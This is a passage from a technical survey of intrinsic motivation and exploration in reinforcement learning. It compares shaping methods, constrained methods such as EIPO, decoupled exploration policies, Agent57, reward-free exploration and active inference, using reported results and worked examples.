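Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to PBIM for a different reason. PBIM takes back the whole bonus at the end of each episode, so the agent gets no net bonus for what it learned, even though it can use that knowledge in the next episode. They define the potential over the agent's entire history across episodes, $\Phi(h)$, so that it can reflect how much the agent has found out. If this potential is bounded and never falls, it can eventually rise only negligibly further. From then on no policy can gain much from it, so the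 best policy for the shaped reward is almost as good at the task as the best policy overall.

In one example, only one of 100 levers gives a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still ended up pulling the rewarded lever every time. When the bonus was for varied behaviour instead, the agent never stopped switching between that lever and others.

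Their larger experiment used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach a flag. The agent loses a point at every step until it gets there. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding distance from the valley floor:

| What the extra reward uses | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance, as a plain bonus | The car learned to avoid the flag and collect more bonus |
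| Current distance, as an ordinary potential | The best policy was preserved, but learning was no better |
| Greatest distance so far in training, as a potential over history | The car reached the flag sooner and the best policy was preserved |

The middle row illustrates the objection. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary potential failed because it soon penalised the car for rolling back down, which the car has to do to build up speed. The greatest distance so far never falls, so using it as the potential brings no penalty for rolling back. A harmless bonus can therefore be useful, but someone had to know that distance from the valley floor matters in this task. Prediction error does not fit the scheme directly because it rises and falls. The researchers propose rewarding the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases, which a noisy TV could not keep raising.

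### EIPO: a constraint on task reward

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that preserving the best policy is the wrong target, because training rarely reaches it and people add extra rewards to get a better result than they would without them. In their experiments, methods that guarantee the best policy is preserved often did worse than training on the extra reward alone. One alternative is to let the bonus change the objective but monitor its effect on the task reward.

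EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), the method that Chen and colleagues tested on 61 Atari games, works this way. Write $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ for the task return of a policy and $J_{\text{mix}}(\pi)$ for its return under the mixed objective. EIPO looks for the policy that maximises $J_{\text{mix}}$ among those that earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\text{mix}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{task}}(\pi').$$

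Curiosity can then only choose between policies that are equally good at the task. Nobody knows the right-hand side in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. Call the curious policy $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ and the task-only policy $\pi_{\text{task}}$. A Lagrange multiplier, $\alpha\ge 0$, acts as a price on any shortfall between them:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\;\Bigl[J_{\text{mix}}(\pi_{\text{mix}})+\alpha\bigl(J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{task}})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

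For the curious policy, this is the same as maximising the ordinary reward sum with a heavier task reward, $(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{task}}+\lambda\,r^{\text{int}}$. Dividing by $1+\alpha$ shows that the bonus has an effective weight of $\lambda/(1+\alpha)$. With a step size $\beta$, the algorithm updates the price by

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\beta\bigl(J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{task}})\bigr).$$

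If the curious policy earns 40 points of task reward and the task-only policy earns 50, the bracketed term is $-10$, so $\alpha$ rises and the curiosity bonus counts for less. If the curious policy earns more task reward than the task-only policy, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus counts for more.

The two policies take turns acting. While the curious policy acts, the task-only policy learns from what happens, so it can learn from places that only curiosity would have found. Then they swap roles. When learning from the other's experience, each policy corrects for how likely it would have been to take the same actions. This correction works only while the two policies behave alike, so the algorithm limits how much they can diverge in one update. EIPO switches roles when the current stage stops improving, because switching at every update made the results worse. It updates $\alpha$ only after a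 stage in which the curious policy has been learning.

In the corridor with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, the agent prefers the task once $\lambda/(1+\alpha)$ falls below 0.35, so $\alpha$ has to exceed about 1.87. If the task-only policy has learned to reach the site, the curious policy earns less task reward than it does, and $\alpha$ rises until the curious policy leaves the corridor. But if neither policy has ever found the site, neither earns any task reward and $\alpha$ does not rise, so EIPO protects only as much of the task as the task-only policy has already learned.

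In the small game with moving dots, $\alpha$ changed much as expected from this reasoning. It fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off when the agent began to find the goal, and rose after about a million steps as the task reward grew. EIPO earned more task reward in this game than RND and slightly more than task-only training.

Across the Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating task-only training (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67) and a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus whose weight faded on a fixed schedule. The multiplier $\alpha$ rose during training in most games, which faded curiosity out, but it fell in some. In *Carnival*, the score jumped as $\alpha$ dropped late in training, so a schedule that only reduces curiosity would have been wrong for that game.

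The individual scores make EIPO look less decisive. Chen and colleagues built both EIPO and the fading bonus on a version of RND that also rescales the task reward by how much it varies. These are mean scores from at least five runs of each method:

| Game | Task reward only | Plain RND | RND, rescaled task reward | Fading bonus | EIPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
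| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *Yars' Revenge* | 92,556 | 73,411 | 85,852 | 77,850 | 149,710 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

In *James Bond*, rescaling alone removed nearly all the damage from plain RND, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* EIPO did no better than rescaling alone. The constraint seems to matter much more in *Yars' Revenge*. In *Gopher*, EIPO scored less than task-only training and far less than plain RND, so the constraint doesn't always hold in practice. Over all the games, though, rescaling did only slightly better than plain RND when each was compared with task-only training, so it can't account for most of EIPO's advantage.

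EIPO's results were less consistent when it used the prediction-error bonus based on the agent's own actions. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so this bonus rewards dying. EIPO reduced the damage but did not remove it. EIPO did poorly in *Enduro*, which the researchers attribute to its inability to switch the bonus off completely. It cannot do so because the bonus's effective weight, $\lambda/(1+\alpha)$, reaches zero only if $\alpha$ grows without limit. The researchers used the same starting value and step size for $\alpha$ as they had with RND, so some tuning might have helped.

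### Other standards for the curious policy

Constrained Intrinsic Motivation reverses the roles of the two rewards. In Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, the agent maximises the intrinsic objective on condition that its task return reaches a required level, and that level is always somewhat higher than the agent's latest return:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\text{int}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge \hat R,\qquad \hat R=c\,J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{previous}}),\quad c>1.$$

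Before the first success, the required level is zero, so the agent only explores. Once it earns some task reward, the requirement starts to rise. With $c=1.1$, a return of 0.5 leads to a requirement of 0.55. Whenever the agent falls short, a multiplier grows, which shrinks the weight of the bonus. When the agent reaches the highest possible return, it can't meet a requirement 10% above it, so it keeps falling short and the bonus fades away. The timing of this decay depends on the agent's progress rather than a fixed schedule.

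This takes less compute than EIPO because it needs no second policy. It also provides less protection, because the requirement is based on the agent's own latest return and drops if that return collapses. EIPO would still have the task-only policy for comparison.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as making a four-legged robot run ten metres. Training on task reward alone failed on all five. Their agent solved them consistently, but did worse when they simply added the bonus to the task reward instead of using the adaptive weight. Part of the success came from people choosing which aspects of the agent's state the bonus covered. For the four-legged robot, these were only its forward position and speed, out of 113 numbers that describe its state. The adaptive weight did not help when a bonus was too weak to lead the agent to the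 reward.

HEPO, a 2025 method by Lee and colleagues, comes from the same laboratory as EIPO and has a similar structure. It requires the combined policy to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the extra reward. Each policy collects half the data in every round, which removes the need for EIPO's switching rule. In the experiments, the extra rewards were hints about how to do simulated robot tasks. People with no expertise wrote some of these hints, and HEPO reached expert-level results even with some of theirs.

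HEPO's constraint makes sense for hints, because a policy that follows good hints is already fairly competent, but it is much weaker for curiosity. In the corridor, a policy trained only on the bonus never leaves and earns no task reward, so a combined policy that also never leaves satisfies the constraint. EIPO's comparison with a task-only policy is the better safeguard when the extra reward is unrelated to the task.

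### Wrong task rewards and conduct during training

All these methods treat the task reward as the definition of what people want. Forbes and colleagues say their work mainly concerns cases where that reward is precisely known and available. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward has no penalty for broken glasses. If the fastest way to clear the table breaks a glass a day, potential-based shaping preserves that policy. EIPO could even penalise a curious policy that found a gentler but slower method, because that method would earn less task reward than breaking glasses.

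The guarantees also apply to the policy at the end of training and barely constrain what the agent does before then. PBIM gives the usual bonus until the last step of an episode, so during training a robot still has a reason to drop a glass to see what happens. The penalty that cancels the bonus comes only after the glass has broken. EIPO compares only total task reward, so it does not account for the broken glass either. Preventing damage during exploration requires a separate constraint on harm.

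An open-ended agent may spend its whole life before either method protects the task. PIES requires a set time at which curiosity stops, and the potential over history protects the task only once the agent has almost nothing left to discover. A household robot that keeps meeting new pans, rooms and requests may never reach that point.

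## Does it help to keep exploring and doing the task apart?

Even if a robot never runs out of new things to discover, its designer can keep curiosity from influencing its task policy by leaving the curiosity bonus out of the reward that trains that policy. Designers have done this by training separate policies for exploration and the task. They have also used a controller to set the level of curiosity for each episode, or had the robot explore in a separate phase before anyone assigns it a task.

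### Two policies that share their data

An agent can train a curious policy and a task policy on the same experience. This requires off-policy learning, in which a policy learns from actions that another policy chose. EIPO's paired policies also learn from each other's experience, but EIPO penalises the curious one for earning less task reward. Without that penalty, the curious policy can pursue the exploration bonus even at the expense of task reward, because only the task policy is used after training.

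Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with training one policy on task reward and an exploration bonus together. The policy is biased while the bonus is above zero. The bonus also changes with every visit, faster than the policy adapts, so an agent may find the most novel state and stay there for a whole episode. Their method, DEEP, trains one policy on task reward and another on the bonus alone. It recalculates the bonus from current visit counts each time it updates the exploring policy, and can update that policy aggressively without disturbing the task policy.

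During training, DEEP chooses actions by multiplying the two policies' probabilities and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1:

$$p(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}\pi_{\text{explore}}(b\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{task}}(b\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the household robot's task policy gives probabilities of 0.70 to carrying a plate, 0.28 to opening a cupboard and 0.02 to dropping a glass, and its exploring policy gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the robot multiplies the two policies' probabilities and rescales the results, it carries the plate 36% of the time, opens the cupboard 58% of the time and drops the glass 5% of the time. It drops glasses much less often than it would from curiosity alone, but still more than twice as often as it would under its task policy, and it mostly opens cupboards. Curiosity therefore still biases the robot's behaviour during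 training, even though it doesn't bias the task policy.

In a 40-by-40 grid, Whitney and colleagues started each agent with 20 episodes of skilled behaviour. The agent with the mixed objective kept exploring instead of settling on the route to the goal. DEEP's task policy learned the route as quickly as an agent with no bonus, and DEEP covered far more of the grid during training.

They then compared DEEP with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that explores by keeping its actions somewhat random. They used four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a harder form with rare rewards and a narrower range of starting positions. Adding a bonus to the reward made soft actor-critic much worse on two of the original tasks and no better on the other two. On the harder tasks, the bonus helped on two and hurt on two. DEEP did at least as well as soft actor-critic on all eight,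 and it learned much faster on the harder ones. It did lose in a hallway that the researchers designed to make it fail, with a tiny goal close to the start. Random movement found this goal sooner than a systematic search for new places, which spent its time on the rest of the hallway.

### When the data do not match the task

DEEP lets the task policy influence which actions the agent tries. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) separates exploration from the task further. Its exploring policy maximises the mixed objective and gathers all the data, and the task policy only learns from that data.

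The task policy then has to learn from behaviour unlike its own. One correction is to weight each recorded action by

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)}.$$

If the task policy would take an action with probability 0.9 and the exploring policy with probability 0.01, each recorded example of that action gets a weight of 90. A few lucky or unlucky examples can then swing the training. If the exploring policy never takes the action, there are no examples to weight.

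Schäfer and colleagues used two small worlds. In DeepSea, the agent must move right at every step to reach the far corner of a grid, so exploring and doing the task lead the same way. In Hallway, the agent must walk to a goal and stay there, and there may be empty cells beyond it that attract a curious agent. The table shows average returns over the whole of training with a count-based bonus:

| World | One policy, mixed objective | Separate task policy, weighted data | Separate task policy, Q-learning |
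|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSea, 10 × 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea, 20 × 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Hallway, goal at 10 of 20 cells | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway, goal at 20 of 40 cells | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, goal at 30 of 60 cells | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without any weighting, failed in every Hallway shown. With weighted data, separation helped in the longer hallways but hurt in the larger DeepSea grid. In a few tasks, the separate policies needed up to 40% fewer episodes to reach high returns than the best single-policy agents. They also worked across a wider range of bonus weights in DeepSea, but in Hallway every method learned little when the weight was very large or very small. These averages come from five runs and vary a lot, so I would not rank the methods by them. They show that a task policy can have the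 right objective and still fail because it lacks suitable data.

In the extreme case, where the exploring policy never leaves the corridor, the task policy's objective is unbiased but its data contains no task reward.

Schäfer and colleagues also trained the exploring policy on the bonus alone. The task policy still solved DeepSea, although the exploring policy never earned much. In Hallway, the growing difference between the two policies hurt the task policy. Penalizing that difference made the results steadier, but it also limits how far the exploring policy can depart from the task policy, which was the reason for separating them.

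### Two values combined at the moment of action

Morere and Ramos keep a single policy but learn two values for each action. $Q(s,a)$ estimates future task reward and $U(s,a)$ estimates future exploration reward. The agent picks the action with the largest combined value:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\bigl[Q(s,a)+\kappa\,U(s,a)\bigr].$$

With a fixed $\kappa$, this is the mixed objective again, because the discounted sum of $r^{\text{task}}+\kappa\,r^{\text{int}}$ splits into these two parts. Here, though, the designer can change $\kappa$ at any time without retraining. If carrying a plate has $Q=6$ and $U=1$, and opening a cupboard has $Q=5$ and $U=4$, the robot opens the cupboard at $\kappa=0.5$, by 7 to 6.5, and carries the plate at $\kappa=0$, by 6 to 5.

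Morere and Ramos tested this in Taxi, a small grid game about picking up a passenger and driving to a destination. Some agents kept separate value estimates for exploration and the task, while others added an ordinary exploration bonus to the task reward. They switched exploration off once an agent had reached a target score in five test runs in a row. Both kinds of agent reached the target nine times out of ten, but those with separate values took 111 episodes on average, compared with 242 for those with a bonus. With exploration off, the agents with separate values scored 0.08 on average, while those with a bonus fell to −33.26 because old bonuses remained in their value estimates.

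Whitney and colleagues found no such benefit. They built a version of their agent that learned the two values separately and followed one policy that maximised the sum, and it never beat the ordinary bonus. The two results are compatible, because that policy still included the bonus when it acted, whereas the Taxi agents gained most when the researchers removed it. Learning the values separately seems to help mainly when the bonus is then removed. Even then, $Q$ may not describe the best task policy, because the agent learned it assuming it would keep acting partly for the bonus.

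### Agent57 picks a level of curiosity for each episode

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, trained 32 policies. Each maximises the mixed objective with its own weight on intrinsic reward and its own discount factor. One gives intrinsic reward zero weight, so it maximises only the game score. Policies that give intrinsic reward more weight generally discount future rewards more heavily. The intrinsic reward multiplies novelty within the current episode, which fades quickly, by a factor between 1 and 5 for novelty over the agent's whole life, which comes from RND and fades slowly.

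Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, picked one of its policies at random for each episode, so it spent as much time on unhelpful levels of curiosity as on helpful ones. Agent57 makes the choice with a bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the bandit picks one of the 32 policies.
2. The agent follows that policy until the episode ends.
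3. The bandit records the total game score, without discounting and without any intrinsic reward.
4. It favours policies that have scored well recently, with some allowance for those it has seldom tried.

The bandit uses only the last 160 episodes, because the policies keep improving and old scores go out of date. While gathering training data, it also picks a policy at random half the time, so even one that always scores badly gets about 1.6% of the episodes. A curious policy therefore gets more than this minimum only if it raises the game score or if there is too little data to tell whether it does. In several games, including *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider*, the best-scoring policies became less curious as training went on. In *Hero*, a very curious policy scored best for almost all of training.

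All 32 policies share what they learn, so curiosity can still affect the task policy. This happened in a test in an empty 15-by-15 room with one coin, where picking up the coin gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The task policy should take the shortest path to the coin, while the most curious policy should visit every other square and avoid the coin so that it can keep exploring. When one network estimated the combined value for both policies, the task policy did worse as the curiosity weight grew. Agent57 therefore uses separate networks to estimate the value of task reward and intrinsic reward. In theory this doesn't change what each policy maximises, but it made learning far more reliable. Without the separate networks, the agent's average score on ten difficult games fell by more than 20%.

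Agent57 was the first agent of its kind to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. Curiosity explains only part of this result. One version of an earlier agent had no intrinsic reward and used its bandit only to choose the discount factor, yet it beat the benchmark in 54 games and had a higher average score than Agent57. *Skiing* in particular needed a very long planning horizon.

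MEME, a successor to Agent57, needed much less play. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), MEME scored about 41,000 in *Alien* after 200 million frames. Agent57 had scored about 3,100 after a billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion.

The bandit needs a task score at the end of each episode, so in the kitchen, the owner must have already assigned a task and something must be able to measure how well it went. A robot that explores before anyone assigns it a task has no such score.

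### What exploration without a reward can guarantee

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a single exploration phase can prepare an agent for every possible task. In this phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. In the planning phase that follows, it receives a reward function, which can be any function, even one designed by an adversary, and must compute a good policy without acting again.

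Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode, with at most 1 point of reward per step. The aim is a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms, the number of exploration episodes that suffices is of the order

$$\frac{H^{5}S^{2}A}{\epsilon^{2}},$$

and no method with the same guarantee can need fewer than the order of $H^{2}S^{2}A/\epsilon^{2}$. With high probability, one such data set then serves any number of later tasks.

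The algorithm creates a small task for each state and time step, with a reward of 1 for being in that state then and 0 otherwise. Solving these tasks produces policies that reach every state the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching. The agent then picks among these policies at random, records what happens and estimates the probability that each action leads to each next state. Any standard planner can use these estimates once the real reward is given. The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect the return of any policy.

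Learning a single known reward takes on the order of $H^{2}SA/\epsilon^{2}$ episodes, so not knowing the task increases the number of episodes by a factor of $S$. An agent that knows the reward only has to learn how much each action is worth, while one that doesn't must learn the probabilities of all the places an action might lead, since a later task could depend on any of them. Jin and colleagues leave open whether fewer episodes would be enough if the possible tasks were limited to a short list fixed in advance.

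Ten times as many states therefore require a hundred times as many episodes. Twenty kitchen objects that can each be in ten places have $10^{20}$ arrangements, and the square of that is $10^{40}$. No robot can explore a kitchen this way, so it has to generalise from arrangements it has seen to ones it has not. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two-phase approach to worlds with a suitable linear structure, and *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) extends it to broader classes of functions. Both guarantees hold only if the world fits the assumed structure, which is hard to verify for a kitchen.

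The theorem also treats every reachable state as worth visiting, because its guarantee covers every possible reward, including those no owner would set. One of those states is a floor covered in broken glass, and the algorithm would train a policy specifically to reach it.

### A robot arm that explores before it gets its goals

The REAL competition (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) turned the two-phase objective into a practical test. Baldassarre compares the two phases to childhood and adulthood. The first edition had 75 subscribers and 6 finalists. Its organisers, Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, reported in *REAL-2019* (2020) that it was very hard.

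The robot is a simulated arm with a gripper and a camera, at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. It explores for 15 million time steps, about 21 hours of simulated time, with no reward or goals. Nobody puts the objects back after it moves them. It then gets 50 goals, each a picture of where the objects should be, and has 50 simulated seconds to reach each goal. An object in exactly the right place scores 1, and the score halves with every 5 centimetres of error.

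Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, built what they describe as the first systems to score above chance. During exploration, the robot stores what the table looked like before and after each action. Given a goal, it searches for a chain of stored actions that leads there. The researchers compared random exploration with a form of curiosity that favoured actions likely to change the scene. These are average scores with one object, over 30 runs:

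| What the robot sees and controls | Random actions in the test | After random exploration | After curious exploration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object position, ready-made sweeping movement | 0.021 | 0.216 | not tested |
| Camera image, ready-made sweeping movement | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Camera image, individual joints | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

Even the best score is below 0.25, which a robot would get by leaving every object 10 centimetres from its target. With two objects, the system that had explored at random scored 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

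Curiosity made the robot hit the object more often, as intended, but hardly improved its score. With the ready-made movement, the share of actions that hit the object rose from about one in six to about half. But performance levelled off after about 8,000 actions, and most of it came from the first 2,000. When the robot controlled its own joints, it learned to push objects off the shelf but never to put them on it. More pushes could not help with goals that required lifting, so much of the extra exploration was wasted. The researchers concluded that the robot should explore to find the actions its planner lacks, which is difficult when it does not yet know its goals.

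### Pretraining on curiosity, from 2021 to 2026

The Unsupervised RL Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) makes the second phase easier by letting the agent practise each task. It has twelve tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent spends 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then 100,000 steps learning one task from that task's reward. The paper compared eight intrinsic rewards, and agents trained with them did not solve the benchmark.

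The agents did worst when they had to learn from camera images. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022), the best of the original methods reached 39.0% of the performance of a task-trained baseline, compared with 17.7% for the same kind of agent with no exploration phase. The paper's own agent reached 93.6%.

Most of the improvement came from changing what the agent carried over from exploration to the task. The earlier agents kept the networks that had learned to choose and value actions by their intrinsic reward. Rajeswar and colleagues kept a world model, which predicts the results of actions and remains accurate when the reward changes. They always discarded the network that had learned how much intrinsic reward to expect from each state. They kept the exploring policy as a starting point for walking and running,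 but discarded it for the arm, because its tendency to move far from the start could make the agent miss the target. They also let the agent plan with its world model during the task. In their comparison of exploration methods, random actions were among the more effective ways to prepare the arm, so seeking novelty did not always justify the extra effort.

Even with world models, Keller and colleagues' exploration-only agents fell well short of task-trained ones in Craftax, though not on many movement tasks. Free exploration seems to prepare an agent fairly well for moving its body, but much less well for a game in which useful results depend on long chains of gathering and crafting.

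Another approach is to use the same data to learn about many goals. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent random goals from a list of 512 in a version of Craftax. Every step updated the agent's value estimates for all 512 goals, whichever one it was pursuing, so an agent sent to collect wood could also learn about standing next to a tree. One network produced all the estimates together, so training was only 34% slower than learning about a single goal. The agent clearly beat ordinary goal-conditioned agents on the 512 goals, but not on a simpler version with 136, and it could do worse on easy goals. Pairing it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network corrected this.

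This reduces the mismatch between exploration data and later tasks, since the agent learns about other goals while pursuing one. But the agent needs the full list of goals in advance and a way to check whether it has achieved each one. The REAL robot had neither while it explored, and a household robot would also lack both if its owner had not yet decided what to ask for.

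## Could exploration follow from the assigned goal, with no separate drive?

The designs so far mostly give an agent a reward for novelty, surprise or learning, and then try to stop that reward from interfering with the task. Another view is that a well-designed agent needs no such reward. It would explore only when information could help it reach its assigned goal, so there would be no second drive to balance against that goal.

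### What one press is worth

Suppose an agent has a known button that pays 0.6 per press and an untried button that pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds. The untried button pays 0.5 on average, so with one press left the agent should use the known one. With $N$ presses left, it can try the untried button once and then keep whichever is better. Half the time it earns $N$, and half the time it earns nothing on the first press and 0.6 on each of the others:

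$$\tfrac12 N+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6\,(N-1)=0.8N-0.3 .$$

Using only the known button yields $0.6N$. Exploring yields more from $N=2$ onward, with a total of 1.3 rather than 1.2 at $N=2$ and 7.7 rather than 6 at $N=10$. The agent stops exploring after one press because that press shows which button is better.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) builds on Howard's 1966 definition of the value of information as the reward a decision maker would give up to have the uncertainty resolved. If someone told the agent which kind of button it had, it would earn $0.8N$ on average from $N$ presses, so the answer is worth $0.2N$. The agent gives up 0.3 in reward if it finds out by trial, however many presses remain.

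Suppose the untried button instead pays either 0.5 every time or 0.1 every time. An information-gain reward for trying it is still $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, because the trial still settles a question with two equally likely answers. But the value of information is zero, because neither answer would make the agent give up the known 0.6. For the same reason, a household robot should not drop a glass to see how it breaks unless the result could change how it clears the table.

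The calculation depends on what the agent believes beforehand. If it believes the first untried button has only a 1% chance of giving a reward of 1, trying it is worthwhile only if the agent has at least 149 presses left.

### Planning over beliefs

Suppose the untried button gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability, and the agent considers every probability equally likely. The average reward is still 0.5, but each press now gives only partial information about that probability. Exploration becomes worthwhile at $N=4$ instead of $N=2$, and the agent may try the button several times before giving up on it. To plan this, the agent has to work out how each possible result would change its beliefs, what it would do next, and so on to the last press.

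In Bayes-adaptive planning, exploration follows from the assigned goal because the state includes the agent's beliefs. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this combination of ordinary state and belief a hyperstate. The policy that maximizes expected task reward over hyperstates explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given the agent's initial beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues defined their potential function over the agent's history because they were shaping the reward for this larger problem.

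The exact solution is hard to compute because there are so many hyperstates. Even without rooms or objects, 20 presses spread over ten buttons with random outcomes can produce about 69 billion different records of successes and failures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) calls the exact solution intractable and approximates it by searching ahead in random simulations. With infinitely many samples, the search provably finds the best policy. In *Bayes-CPACE*, Lee, Choudhury and colleagues (2018) handle continuous problems by planning over a finite set of representative states, beliefs and actions, and prove that the result is close to the best.

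Approximations that need less computation than exact planning can lose the benefit. Wei describes one that assumes the agent will know the state fully after its next step, so the agent never acts to gather information. Another acts on the task when the agent is fairly certain of the state, and otherwise picks actions that reduce its uncertainty. This switch is an arbitration rule that exact planning would not need.

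### Regret per bit, and bonuses that fade

Information-directed sampling avoids planning far ahead. Before each action, the agent calculates what *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) calls the information ratio:

$$\Psi=\frac{\Delta^{2}}{g}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is an action's expected regret, or how much less it is expected to earn than the best action, and $g$ is the number of bits the action reveals about which action is best. The agent picks the action, or random mixture of actions, with the smallest ratio.

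In the first button example, an agent that always knew the best button would earn 0.8 per press on average. The known button earns 0.2 less than this and gives no information, so its ratio is infinite. The untried button earns 0.3 less on average but gives one bit of information, so its ratio is 0.09 and the agent tries it. The agent would ignore the button that pays 0.5 or 0.1, because that button's payoff can't affect which button is best. Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies every ratio by 100 and leaves the choice unchanged, so the designer doesn't need to set an exchange rate between reward and information. But the ratio doesn't depend on how many presses remain, so the agent would try the untried button even on its last press, at an expected loss of 0.1 compared with the known button.

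In longer tasks, useful information may arrive several steps after the action that leads to it, as when a robot opens a door to look into the next room. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) therefore measures information over several steps, and the designer has to choose how many.

Another compromise is to keep an exploration bonus but make it fade as uncertainty falls. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the bonus is the information an action is expected to give about how the world works. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this bonus fades to zero and the agent's value estimates converge to those for the task alone. In practice, the agent estimates the bonus by training several networks to predict what happens next and measuring how much they disagree. Pure noise causes little disagreement once all the networks have learned how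 noisy it is.

One test of this used a version of Mountain Car in which the amount of noise varied with position and speed. An agent that planned ahead with the bonus reached the flag within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. When the bonus was instead the total uncertainty of the prediction, including noise, the agent succeeded in 8 of 20.

However, the bonus can fade very slowly. For smooth worlds, the paper derives a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$ after $n$ observations, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. Halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data if $d/\alpha$ is 1, and 4,096 times as much if it is 10. The bonus also still has a scaling factor, and it rewards the agent for learning facts that can't affect the task, such as whether the second button pays 0.5 or 0.1.

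### Active inference and the missing weight

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that comes from neuroscience, puts the goal and the search for information into one quantity. The designer describes the goal as a probability distribution, $\tilde p(o)$, that gives high probability to the observations the agent should prefer. The agent then chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

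$$G(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln \tilde p(o)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(Q(x\mid o)\,\Vert\,Q(x\mid\pi)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $o$ is a future observation, $x$ is the unknown state of the world, and $Q$ stands for the agent's beliefs. The first term is low when the agent expects preferred observations, and the second is low when it expects to learn a lot. Both terms are in units of information, which Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, call a "common (information-theoretic) currency". According to *Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction*, choosing plans this way "theoretically dissolves the exploration-exploitation dilemma".

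Sharing units does not settle how much task reward a unit of information is worth. To assign a task, the designer has to turn its reward $r$ into preferences, for example with $\tilde p(o)\propto e^{k\,r(o)}$, where $k$ sets how strong they are. Wei shows that the agent's reward is then proportional to

$$r+\frac{1}{k}\,(\text{information gain}),$$

which is the mixed objective with $\lambda=1/k$.

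In the button example, the agent's choice depends heavily on $k$. Apart from a constant they share, the known button scores $0.6k$ and the first untried button scores $0.5k+0.69$. The agent tries the untried button if $k$ is below about 6.9, however many presses remain. With $k=10$ it never does, even with a thousand presses left, and misses out on about 200 points on average. With $k=1$ it tries the button even on its last press, when the information is useless. If $k$ is below about 2.3, it also tries the button that pays 0.5 or 0.1.

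The number of presses has no effect because standard active inference scores a fixed plan as if the agent would not revise its beliefs along the way. Wei treats the information term as partly compensating for this. Adding the term provably improves such a planner's guaranteed performance if, among other conditions, the designer has made the preferences strong enough for task reward to outweigh information.

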